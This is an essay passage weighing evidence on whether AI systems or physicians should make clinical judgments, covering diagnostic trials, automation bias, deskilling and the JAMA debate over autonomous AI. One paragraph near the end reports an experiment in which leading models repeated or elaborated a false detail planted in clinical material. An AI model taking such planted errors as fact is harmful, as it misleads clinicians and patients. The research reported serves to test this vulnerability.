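In all of these studies, somebody else had collected the information. A critique on the oncologist Vinay Prasad's website argues that this is the "hidden feature" of every study in which a model beats physicians, because a human expert assembled and checked the case before the model received it. It cites work by Paul Hager and colleagues on 2,400 real patients, in which models did much worse when they received each piece of information only on request. Hager's team tested versions of Llama 2, which was weak even when the paper appeared in 2024. "Every study" is also too strong, since Brodeur's team used emergency records as they stood, although a nurse had written the triage notes.

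Google's AMIE, a conversational system built to make diagnoses, takes the patient's history itself. In a simulation published in Nature in 2025, actors playing patients exchanged text messages with AMIE or a primary care physician, and specialists rated the conversations. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the essay on autonomous AI, summarize the ratings in a reply that the physician Robert Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. Specialists rated AMIE favorably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases and the physicians in 50%. For past medical history the figures were 85% and 50%, and for medications 68% and 45%.

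The physicians were at a disadvantage because few of them normally see patients by typing. The actors also had a script, so there was a definite set of facts to find, and nobody had to work out whether a frightened patient was playing down her symptoms. The result makes it hard to argue that only a person can take a history, but it doesn't show how AMIE would perform in a clinic.

There is less evidence from real patients. The critique on Prasad's site gives a figure of 56% for AMIE's diagnoses of 100 real patients, with a physician supervising every conversation, and presents it as a collapse. But it gives no figure for physicians diagnosing the same patients, and we don't know whether the 56% counts only AMIE's first choice or its whole list, so we can't conclude that AMIE did worse than a doctor would have.

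In a trial reported in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether ordinary chatbots helped 1,298 members of the British public decide what might be wrong in a described medical situation and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three LLMs, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The LLMs named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the descriptions directly, but participants using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the other group.

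Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study", mainly because the participants weren't ill. They argue that a participant who read that somebody had the worst headache of their life might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", whereas the person with the headache would describe it correctly and repeat it when asked. That is a real weakness, but patients also leave things out in ordinary consultations, as Andrade observed. Part of the trouble in Bean's study was also that participants failed to include the chatbot's correct suggestions in their final answers, and being ill wouldn't obviously help with that.

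AMIE's results are compatible with Bean's, contrary to their second objection, because the systems had different tasks. Google built AMIE to question patients, while the chatbots in Bean's study mostly responded to whatever people typed. Better questioning might well have helped many of Bean's participants. Bean's study involved no clinicians, so it can't show whether AI extends clinical judgment. It tests a kind of substitution that is already common, in which a patient consults a chatbot without a clinician, and it suggests that an accurate model isn't enough to make that safe.

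Emanuel and Baker-Butler find a study of real patients and physicians most persuasive. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 virtual urgent care visits. In each visit, software first questioned the patient by chat and recommended tests or treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient by video and made the decision. Reviewers later rated 77% of the software's recommendations and 67% of the physicians' decisions as optimal.

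Emanuel and Baker-Butler take this as proof that AI can beat a physician in the loop outside of tidy written cases. It is the best evidence of that so far, but it has several weaknesses. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, and if many didn't, the study compared AI with physicians working more or less alone. A physician may also have departed from the guideline because of something the patient said that didn't reach the record the reviewers used. The complaints were simple, and the software gave no recommendation when its confidence was low. K Health, which makes the software, funded the study, and nobody followed the patients to see who got better.

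In these visits, the software's advice appeared better than what physicians ended up doing. That supports substitution for uncomplicated infections. The study provides little evidence about extension because it didn't establish how the advice affected the physicians' reasoning.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Physicians lose the benefit of AI when they reject its good advice, and may do worse than with no AI at all when they accept its bad advice. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested directly for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own information.

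*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

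Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the top diagnosis alone, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, it would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. On that assumption, these physicians resisted the wrong advice more often than not, but it led them to miss roughly 3 in 10 of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

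The 14-point drop is relative to physicians who had good AI advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), an announcement of a talk about the trial, describes it as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, but the trial had no unassisted group. Physicians without AI might have scored below 73%, in which case even advice that was wrong half the time would have improved their scores.

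The missing group matters less for the question of extension or substitution, because both groups read the same cases and only the recommendations differed. Whenever that difference changed a physician's diagnosis, the AI's output had settled the decision. The trial therefore shows substitution among physicians who were free to ignore the AI and trained to question it. It can't show how often correct output also settled the decision, because careful and hurried physicians would then give the same answer.

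Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists as well. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 of them read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience protected them, but not by much. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include an unaided baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

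Angelo mentions another study, from December 2025, in which 67% of physicians who had at first recommended against treatment changed their minds after an AI recommended it. This figure measures the AI's influence, not physicians' errors. If the AI was right, changing their minds may have improved their decisions.

Experiments like these may understate the problem, because an attentive physician can notice when half of the recommendations are wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a related tendency, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely the more reliable it is. An AI that errs once in 50 cases gives its user little reason to stay alert. But it also leaves far fewer errors to catch, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a 2% error rate with every error missed to a 20% error rate with some errors corrected by clinicians.

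Some evidence also comes from ordinary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi and neighboring Kiambu, built an LLM tool called AI Consult into its medical records. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had asked the tool for advice.

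The reviewers judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, a combined 58%. The clinicians' own first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 visits, and the tool reduced the risk in only 118 visits. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all visits.

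On these figures, clinicians adopted bad advice more readily than good advice, the opposite of what a useful adviser needs. However, a reviewer who finds a harmful recommendation in the final note can't be certain that the clinician wouldn't have written it anyway, and a clinician who already favored a drug would agree with a tool that recommended it. Such agreement would be the false confirmation that Pozzi and colleagues warn about. The follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

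### Whether patients do better

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But several of its authors worked for Penda Health, and reviewers found the errors in the records. The comparison didn't settle whether patients recovered better. Penda then tested a later version of the tool.

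*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a tool that ran on GPT-4o. Between April and July 2025, the researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool automatically checked officers' notes as they typed and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. Officers could ignore it.

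The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered another harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

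The raw rates and the adjusted odds point in opposite directions because the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the control group. The adjustment in effect compares officers within the same clinic, where the tool looked slightly better.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can change few outcomes. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so its standards were already fairly high, and two weeks is a short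 time to see the effects of, for instance, better blood pressure control.

The notes did improve. Reviewers who examined 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses this trial to warn against taking better process as a sign of better care. Hospitals have learned over decades that improving what they measure doesn't always help patients. Many of the studies in which AI beats physicians, including Zeltzer's, also measure process.

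In a review of 1,000 red alerts, a panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 92% of the tool's responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and just 42 as unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases, so the great majority of the unjustified responses must have been to advice that was sound or at least harmless.

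This looks very much like the 36 patients in the invented example. The officers' own reasoning, or their habits, still settled most decisions, so the tool didn't replace their judgment, but it also didn't extend it as far as it could have. Agweyu and colleagues note that the tool didn't change how often officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, and suggest that the practice may be too deeply ingrained. Treatment failure might have fallen further if officers had followed every red alert, but we can't tell from a trial in which they were free to ignore the advice.

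Cancer screening has produced clearer results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main trials. MASAI, a Swedish trial whose full results cover 105,934 women, compared the standard two readers per mammogram with a system that used an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each one. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced their reading by 44%. Extra detections are useful only if they include cancers that would have caused trouble, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which shows that AI-supported screening was no worse and possibly a little better. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms.

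MASAI combined substitution with extension. For most women, the software replaced a second radiologist, and it also marked suspicious areas for the radiologist who remained. The trial tested both uses together, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone. It shows that removing one human judgment can coincide with better results when another remains.

In colonoscopy, software draws a box on the live video around anything that might be a polyp, and the endoscopist decides what it is and whether to remove it. Alessandro Repici and colleagues randomized 685 patients and found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. This is among the clearest examples of extension in the trials, because the endoscopist can immediately check each box by looking. But most of the additional adenomas were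 under a centimeter, and the trial didn't measure whether finding them prevented cancer.

A trial of 900 people with diabetes tested an autonomous system designed to substitute for a specialist. The system examined photographs of the retina for damage, and no specialist reviewed the results. It correctly flagged 87.2% of those who had the eye disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. The trial shows that the system was accurate enough for this one task, but not whether adding a clinician would have improved the results, because no group had clinicians working with the software.

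### Losing the skill

Some clinicians who rely on AI may become worse at working without it, an effect called deskilling. The most cited evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centers in Poland that began using AI for some colonoscopies at the end of 2021. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

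The endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop of six percentage points within three months. A drop that large would be alarming if AI had caused it.

The study was not randomized, so it can't establish that deskilling caused the drop in detection. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, particularly if staff tended to use AI for patients they thought were at higher risk. The centers were also busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 in the first period to nearly 1,400 in the second, and hurried endoscopists miss more. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, compared with 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Since randomized trials show that the software raises detection, something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as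 the patients or the workload, though deskilling may still account for part of the drop.

Sánchez, who searched the literature until August 2026, treats the finding as a signal from a single study open to confounding, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. A better test would randomize endoscopists to use AI or not for several months, then have all of them work without it on comparable patients. It could also check whether the skill returns after a few weeks of practice, as one might hope with people who have done the procedure thousands of times.

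Even if deskilling is real, some physicians doubt that it is always a loss. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Physicians have largely given up other skills with few regrets, such as tasting urine to diagnose diabetes.

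Chehade's argument works when the new method also handles the situations that used to require the old skill. AI for colonoscopy doesn't yet do that if endoscopists still have to find the polyps it misses. In the same article, Eric Poon of Duke Health describes the more immediate difficulty: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." The AI may be unavailable because a network fails or a clinic can't afford the software.

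Deskilling also lowers the team's accuracy but not the AI's. In the 400-patient example, suppose long reliance on the AI lowers the clinicians' own accuracy from 75% to 65% and nothing else changes. The team's accuracy falls from 86.25% to about 82%, while the AI alone stays at 90%. This would matter little to a hospital that planned to let the AI work unsupervised, except that it would lose its backup for when the system goes down. But a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes would be losing the skill it depends on, and it would find out only if it regularly tested its clinicians without the AI.

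## Whether clinical judgment has to be human

A trial can compare the accuracy of clinicians, AI systems and teams of both. Some physicians and philosophers think that no such comparison could settle who should decide, because they regard judgment as something only a person can exercise. Others simply expect clinicians to do better. People who want judgment to stay human may be making any of three claims:

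- **AI cannot judge.** It lacks something that judgment requires, however good its answers look.
- **AI judges worse.** It can reach conclusions about patients, but clinicians reach better ones.
- **AI should not judge, even if it judges better.** Some decisions belong to people for reasons other than accuracy.

A trial could refute the claim that AI makes worse clinical judgments than humans do, but it could not refute the claim that AI should not make those judgments at all. People in this debate often defend one claim with evidence for another.

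### Tacit knowledge, presence and the single patient

The usual argument that AI cannot judge has four premises:

1. Judgment draws on knowledge that clinicians can't put into words.
2. It draws on being in the room with the patient and noticing cues that nobody records.
3. It fits general medical knowledge to one particular patient.
4. AI can do none of this.

*Why is the idea of AI completely replacing physicians a pseudo-problem* (Monajemi, 2025) makes a similar argument, citing AI's lack of a body, limited understanding of everyday language and inability to exercise judgment. The last point repeats the conclusion, and the point about language is hard to maintain now that patients describe their symptoms to LLMs in ordinary words.

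The premise about unspoken knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who trained as a physician, worked as a chemist and then became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) Polanyi described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs and some faint blotches between them, and the radiologist seems to be making things up. After weeks of looking at films and listening to experts, the student starts to see the lungs, and later the scars and signs of disease in them. According to Polanyi, experts rely on many details without attending to them, so they can attend to the whole.

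This was a serious objection to MYCIN, because its builders had to get specialists to state their rules. It is much weaker against a neural network, which learns from labeled examples as Polanyi's student did. Nobody told the network that detects a weak heart from an ECG what to look for, and nobody could have. Polanyi might have answered that the network doesn't know anything, since he thought of knowing as an act of personal commitment. Even if he was right, the network's answers would be just as accurate.

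*The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (Chida, 2026) makes the case for a clinician's presence. As a student, Chida, who now directs a residency program at Johns Hopkins, told a supervisor that a woman with abdominal pain and constipation probably had irritable bowel syndrome. The supervisor asked her the same questions Chida had asked, then noticed that she was looking at the ground and asked what was on her mind. Her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and the woman was afraid that she had it too. Chida concludes that AI reasons well with the information it receives but "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist."

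The supervisor clearly gave better care than Chida had, but irritable bowel syndrome was still the most likely diagnosis. His question revealed the woman's fear and a fact that mattered for her future screening. A routine question about family history might have revealed the same fact. In Google's simulation with actors, specialists rated AMIE favorably for drawing out family history in 50% of cases and the physicians in 21%, according to Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to Wachter. AMIE chose its own questions, so AI can already decide, to some extent, what deserves attention.

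AMIE worked by text, however, and couldn't have seen anyone look at the ground. A system with a camera might have, but it would also have needed to recognize that this was unusual for her, which the supervisor could do because he had known her for a long time. Having a body and eyes wasn't enough either, since Chida had both and missed it. Chida accepts that AI will probably replace physicians who ask their questions and announce a plan without really observing the patient.

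Touch is harder to replace than sight. The review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future* lists the absence of a physical examination among AI's limitations. An LLM can't press on the abdomen of the 74-year-old woman with severe pain, but a nurse or physician can do so and tell the LLM that her abdomen is soft. This is a good reason to keep a person in the room, but not a reason for that person to make the diagnosis.

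Psychological diagnosis is a harder case for AI because the clinician's reactions may be part of the evidence. In *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, Pierotti and Cremaschi (2026) point out that several explanations of a patient's distress often fit the facts equally well. Psychologists then rely on abduction, forming a plausible explanation and revising it as they learn more. Pierotti and Cremaschi suggest that clinicians' emotional responses to the patient help guide this process, and that AI processes only a representation of the encounter. They accept that an AI system showed one kind of abduction when it disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but doubt that this ability carries over to interpreting a person's life.

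To their credit, they describe results that would weaken their proposal, such as AI producing case formulations (accounts of how a patient's symptoms arise and persist) as good as clinicians' from the conversation alone. They also mention clinical supervisors, who help interpret patients they have never met. Supervisors have met other patients, but their usefulness suggests that a therapist can put much of what matters in an encounter into words.

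The premise about the single patient is older than AI. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because something about this one may make the outcome certain either way. In 1989 the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl replied that if someone had to play Russian roulette once, nobody would call the choice between a gun with one bullet and a gun with five arbitrary just because the event is unique.

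Clinicians also understand individual patients through generalizations. Severe pain with a soft abdomen suggests a blocked artery because of what physicians found in earlier patients. Allport's objection does point to a real difficulty, because the woman belongs to many groups, such as people in their seventies, people with an irregular pulse and people with sudden pain, and blocked arteries are more common in some than in others. Finding the narrowest group that still contains enough past patients to learn from takes skill. A program with millions of records may be better at this than a physician who has seen five such cases.

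These premises therefore don't show that AI cannot judge. They could still support the claim that AI judges worse, if tacit knowledge, presence and familiarity with the patient lead clinicians to better conclusions. Psychologists have been testing that since the 1940s.

### Statistical rules against clinicians

Grove and Meehl, who reviewed this research in 1996, trace it back to a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin. Sarbin compared how well counselors and a formula predicted new college students' grades. The formula used only high school record and an aptitude test score. The counselors also had interviews, personality tests and a long questionnaire, but they did no better than the formula.

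Meehl, who practiced psychotherapy himself, collected about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In nearly all of them, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health or behavior. Rules did clearly better in 63 studies, clinicians in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

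Clinicians fell further behind the rules when they had interviewed the person, which is awkward for anyone who values presence. Training and experience made no measurable difference. In the eight studies in which clinicians outperformed the rule, they usually had more data.

Much of a rule's advantage over a clinician is consistency, so a simple rule can predict better. It gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a clinician may weigh the same symptom differently from one day to the next. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even formulas with random weights could predict better than experts, provided each factor counted in the right direction. Clinicians also seldom learn whether their predictions were right, so they have little chance to correct their habits.

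The clinicians in these studies were free to use whatever tacit knowledge they had. If it had made their predictions more accurate, the results should have shown it. Polanyi may well have been right that experts know more than they can tell, but some of their tacit beliefs are wrong, and they have no easy way of finding out which ones.

However, many of the studies came from psychology, where outcomes such as reoffending are hard for anyone to predict, so they may apply less to a physician who can order a scan. They also tested prediction, which is only part of deciding what to do. And clinicians or researchers had often gathered the facts that the rule then combined, so the studies give good reason to let a formula combine evidence but don't show that it could collect that evidence.

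### The broken leg

Meehl thought that clinicians should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. Anyone sensible would ignore it after learning that he has just broken his leg and is wearing a cast that won't fit in a theater seat.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula. Anyone can verify it, it almost certainly keeps the professor at home, and it's too rare for the formula to have included it. A clinician's feeling that a patient "seems too motivated to relapse" is a weaker reason because it is hard to verify, nobody knows how well it predicts anything, and the formula may already include whatever lies behind it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

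Overruling the program also becomes riskier as it improves. A hypothetical clinician might catch every mistake the program makes, which no real clinician could do, but also overrule 1 in every 100 of its correct answers because of an exception that isn't there.

| Program's accuracy | Mistakes fixed per 1,000 patients | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | about 10 |
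| 99.9% | 1 | about 10 |

The clinician is equally skilled in all three rows, but is very useful in the first and harmful in the last. Emanuel makes the same point in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), also using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

But diagnostic AI is far from 99.9% accurate on difficult cases, and the table gives all errors equal weight. Catching one missed mesenteric ischemia could be worth ten unnecessary scans.

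LLMs also change the broken-leg example. Meehl's formula had no place to enter a broken leg, so a person had to overrule its prediction. A physician can tell an LLM about the leg, and it will very likely predict that the professor will stay home. But someone still has to notice the cast and mention it. This may be the part of Meehl's exception that lasts longest, and it gives clinicians a reason to add facts more often than they overrule conclusions.

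### From five tasks to better care

On August 17, 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the physician and health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They reject the claim that AI's clinical judgment is worse than a physician's.

They first argue that AI now equals or surpasses physicians at five cognitive tasks. The examples below come from summaries in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration* (2026).

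| Task | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | In 159 simulated visits, physicians rated AMIE's review of symptoms favorably in 88% of cases and human physicians' in 35% |
| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases; 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Choosing tests | On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost |
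| Treatment | AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of simulated visits and primary care physicians in 37% |
| Chronic disease | Patients whose insulin a voice-based AI adjusted reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with usual care |

Some of these margins would probably be smaller in a fair contest. The physicians in the Microsoft comparison had no access to the colleagues, textbooks or internet they would normally use for a difficult case. The insulin trial is the only one of the five that treated real patients, and it had just 16 in each group, according to a critique posted on Prasad's website.

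Emanuel and colleagues infer that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, keeping a physician in charge of it will usually make the results worse. They rely on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people tended to worsen the performance of a more accurate AI, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. They suggest two causes, deskilling and algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a program's advice even when they know it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of the studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

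They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and physicians still do best working together, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists. Medical Economics adds that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including in cases with atypical features. These exceptions fit the argument, which depends on AI being better at the task. But they also mean that a hospital would have to establish that AI is better for each task, and perhaps for each kind of patient.

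The evidence is also aging quickly. Emanuel and colleagues set aside a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, the same objection applies to the studies that favor AI. Because of their age, these studies probably understate what AI can do alone, but they may overstate or understate how well physicians work with it.

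A bigger gap in the evidence is that researchers mostly tested the five tasks separately, often starting from a correct history. In a real visit, an AI that misunderstood the history could then choose the guideline treatment for the wrong disease. Physicians' errors also carry over from one step to the next, so researchers need to test the whole visit to learn whether physicians or AI would do better.

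John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects on different grounds to drawing conclusions about care from AI's performance on tasks. Quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, he allowed that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but said that "medicine is not a collection of tasks." He told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't by itself the practice of medicine. The AMA's framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), likewise describes core responsibilities that physicians have kept through every earlier change of tools. None of this shows that AI is less accurate. If Whyte concedes Emanuel's point about tasks, he has to defend physicians' role by what they contribute besides accuracy, or by arguing that AI should not judge.

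The Khoslas have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, which made several of the models in the studies they cite. Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a follow-up essay, acknowledges his investment in his son's company and describes it as a company where doctors supervise AI assistants. Curai would presumably gain if regulators let the assistants work alone. The Medical Republic reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings.

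Prasad, who finds the central claim plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a poor defense of the practice, but he is right that the practice isn't unique to this essay. The AMA also represents people whose incomes depend on the answer. A financial interest is a good reason to check which studies the authors chose and which they dismissed, but it can't show that their conclusion is false.

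### Curated facts and the doorman

The essay was partly aimed at Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. In his book *A Giant Leap*, Wachter had predicted that physicians with AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". He answered in August 2026 with a Substack post, "On Straw Men and Doormen". Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply appeared on his Substack in September as "Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited".

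Wachter agreed with more of the essay than most of its critics did. He accepted that AI given "a curated set of facts" will often make better diagnoses and management decisions than physicians, and that physicians may get in the way when they intervene. But he questioned who would curate those facts. He argued that patients usually don't know which parts of their story matter, so a physician has to find out by asking. He cited the Oxford trial in which members of the public did poorly with chatbots. Emanuel and Baker-Butler responded by citing AMIE's interviews and the urgent care study.

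Wachter concedes much of this in his introduction to their reply. He expects AI to learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary of the problem, a skill that many physicians had until recently considered distinctly human. On this point, the two sides now disagree mainly about timing.

Another problem, which may last longer, is that an AI can take mistakes in medical records as fact. The critique on Prasad's website cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. The critique also describes a real record that listed a patient as pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. It argues that the physician is the only one in a clinic trying to establish what is true. This is too generous to physicians, who wrote many of those records and often copy old diagnoses from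 one note to the next. But unlike an AI that works only from the record, a physician who doubts it can ask the patient.

The doorman comes from an example by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. A hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, so it installs an automatic door and saves his wages. It notices only later that he also hailed taxis, kept watch on the street and greeted regular guests by name. Wachter worries that hospitals will define physicians by diagnosis and treatment, and discover only after they are gone what else they did.

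Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the doorman analogy wonderful but inapplicable, because keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year in the United States, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were taking drugs that the American Geriatrics Society considers inappropriate for them. They compare a physician supervising AI to a person driving a car with automatic safety features, an arrangement they say leads to 70% more deaths than Waymo's driverless cars would.

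These are strong reasons not to treat current care as safe. But the 12 million wrong diagnoses support autonomous AI only if it would make fewer, and most of the evidence that it would comes from simulations and written cases. The prescribing figures are even weaker evidence for autonomy, since a simple alert can check an order against a list of drugs while the physician stays in charge. The comparison with cars is limited because a driver who never crashes has done nearly everything a passenger wants, while a patient with the right diagnosis and prescription may still need someone to persuade them to take the drug.

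One weakness of the doorman analogy, which their reply doesn't mention, is that the hotel could hire someone else to greet guests. Prasad suggests that long conversations about the end of life take up perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and wonders whether a nurse or a palliative care doctor could have them instead. He imagines that Emanuel and colleagues would prefer an AI and a kind local nurse who visits at home to an oncologist in a cold clinic. Some patients surely would too. To show that physicians are needed, Wachter would have to find contributions that depend on the same person making the decision and caring for the patient. The supervisor in Chida's story may have made one, because he knew both the woman and what her sister's cancer meant for her.

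### Good process and good outcomes

Emanuel and Baker-Butler weigh lost accuracy against whatever else physicians contribute. Ranji, a hospital physician, doubts that the studies have measured even the lost accuracy in a way that matters to patients. He draws on a distinction that the physician Avedis Donabedian introduced in the 1960s between structure (what a hospital has, such as staff and equipment), process (what its clinicians do, such as ordering the right test) and outcome (what happens to the patient).

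A better process doesn't always lead to a better outcome, as in the Kenyan trial, and grading hospitals on process can distort care. Medicare used to grade American hospitals on whether pneumonia patients got antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Some hospitals responded by giving antibiotics to more people who turned out not to have pneumonia. Four of the five tasks in the JAMA essay are processes, and so is much of the fifth.

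How much this matters depends on the process. Finding a blocked artery strongly affects survival, because surgeons can reopen it, while following a guideline for a cough that will clear up anyway hardly affects it. The objection also applies to physicians, since no trial shows that patients do better when a physician supervises an accurate AI than when the AI works alone. Ranji asks for direct comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience, and the JAMA essay gives no reason to refuse them.

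Emanuel agrees that such studies are necessary, and told Southwick that a lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding them back. Regulators want evidence before they allow autonomous care, but researchers need permission before they can produce that evidence. Narrow tasks, like reading photographs of the retina, have avoided this problem because mistakes are easier to define and a specialist can check the results afterward.

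### If AI judges better

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, argued that accuracy was sometimes the wrong test. In 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues had suggested that a computer could provide therapy to several hundred patients an hour. This appalled Weizenbaum, who knew how little his own program understood. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he distinguished calculation, which reaches an answer by following rules, from judgment, which draws on values and the experience of living a human life.

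Weizenbaum recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, once asked him what judges know that people can't tell a computer, and that McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that people learn a great deal from having bodies, growing up in families and depending on one another, and that no machine could come to know it in the same way. This is another version of the claim that AI cannot judge. But he also insisted that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, including any work that requires respect, understanding and love between people.

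No benchmark could refute Weizenbaum's principle, and many people will find it convincing for psychotherapy. But it covers less of medicine than it may seem to. Measuring an ejection fraction doesn't require love, and a patient with a blocked artery mainly wants it found. The principle applies best where the relationship is part of the treatment, or where the decision depends on what the patient values.

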